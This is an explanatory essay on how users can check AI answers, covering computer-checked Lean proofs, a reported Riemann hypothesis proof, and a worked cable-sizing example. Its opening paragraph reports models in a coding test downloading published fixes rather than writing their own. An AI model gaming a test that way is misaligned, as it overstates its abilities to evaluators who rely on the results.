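A model may also pass the tests without writing the fix itself. In the Jais 3 developers' tests on real bug reports, models with internet access tried to download the published fix instead of writing their own. Passing with a downloaded fix would show that the code worked, but it would overstate what the models could do. The developers then ran the test offline.

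Mathematics allows a stronger check, because a proof covers every case. In Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, the author writes both the theorem and the proof unambiguously. A program then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules and rejects the proof if any step fails, however convincing the argument sounds.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. An ordinary text of that length would almost certainly contain errors, since a one-in-a-million chance of error per line would produce about 17. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain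 the language and its mathematics library, certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed it by computer, along with a shorter version of 76,000 lines, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Nobody had to trust Claude or read all 17 million lines. People still had to confirm that the theorem written in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean would also accept a proof of a subtly different theorem. They also had to confirm that the proof doesn't assume anything unproved. Both take much less work than checking the argument.

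Law and medicine have no equivalent because their premises and rules aren't fixed in this way. Whether a landlord acted "reasonably" depends on how a judge reads the facts and earlier cases, and another judge may disagree. Whether a drug will help a patient depends on that patient's body, and trials of other people give only probabilities. A computer could confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but the dispute is usually about whether the premises are true or which rule applies. A computer can still check parts of an answer, such as whether a quotation appears in a judgment, how many days remain before a deadline, or whether the arithmetic behind a dose is right.

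### A checking routine for one question

Most answers therefore leave some checking to the user. Suppose someone in Britain wants to run a pottery kiln in a workshop 40 metres from the house and asks a chat model how thick the underground cable should be.

The first message should contain all the conditions: the distance, the kiln's current (32 amps), the supply voltage (230 volts), the type of cable, how it will be laid and what else it will feed. This step has the most evidence. Experiments by Laban and colleagues, and by Li and colleagues on newer models, found that complete messages work better. Both used simulated users, so they don't show whether people will manage to write such messages. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, about half of the opening messages the researchers read left out something necessary.

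One detail can change the answer here. A long cable loses some voltage on the way, and the loss in volts is

$$V = \frac{r \times I \times L}{1000}$$

where I is the current in amps, L is the length in metres, and r is the cable's loss in millivolts per amp per metre, which comes from a published table. For a common type of armoured cable, the results are:

| Thickness | r | Voltage lost | Share of 230 volts |
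|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm² | 11 | 14.1 V | 6.1% |
| 6 mm² | 7.3 | 9.3 V | 4.1% |
| 10 mm² | 4.4 | 5.6 V | 2.4% |

The usual British limit for voltage drop is 5%, or 3% for lighting. A 6 mm² cable meets the limit for the kiln alone, but the user needs 10 mm² if the same cable also feeds the workshop's lights. A user who mentions the lights only in the fourth message is relying on the model to change its earlier answer.

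If the model keeps answering 6 mm², it is worth starting a new conversation with a summary of the facts, though the evidence for this is thinner. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did better with all the details in a new conversation than when the user restated them at the end of the old one. But when Li and colleagues blanked out newer models' earlier replies, the average score rose only slightly. A summary written by the model could carry the mistake over, so it makes sense for the user to write it and leave out the model's conclusions, although neither experiment tested who should write it.

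Next, the user should open the source that the model cites for the 7.3 and find the row in the table. The 7.3 may be a real figure for a cable with different insulation, while the loss for the user's cable is 7.9. Fan and colleagues found that real sources often don't support the claims they are cited for, even when the model has web search. In *Catch Me if You Search*, participants who ran their own searches became better at judging both true and false text, though the experiment measured their ratings, not what they did afterwards.

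The calculation, 7.3 × 32 × 40 / 1000 = 9.3 volts, takes a minute. Arithmetic needs no trial to show that it works, but people don't always use the checks they have. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study missed many wrong answers even though they could run the code. If the model runs the calculation as code, it avoids arithmetic slips, but the answer will still be wrong if the model enters the wrong length.

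The checks described so far test only what the answer contains. An electrician would also ask how much heat the cable can shed where it is buried, how quickly the power cuts off in a fault and how the workshop is earthed. A user who has never heard of these questions won't notice that the answer leaves them out. Specialists paid by researchers to grade answers have found many such omissions, but none of those studies measured how many an ordinary consultation would catch. The main reason to consult a specialist is the harm a mistake could do. A badly chosen cable can start a fire, and in England a new circuit like this one normally needs a registered electrician or building control approval anyway.
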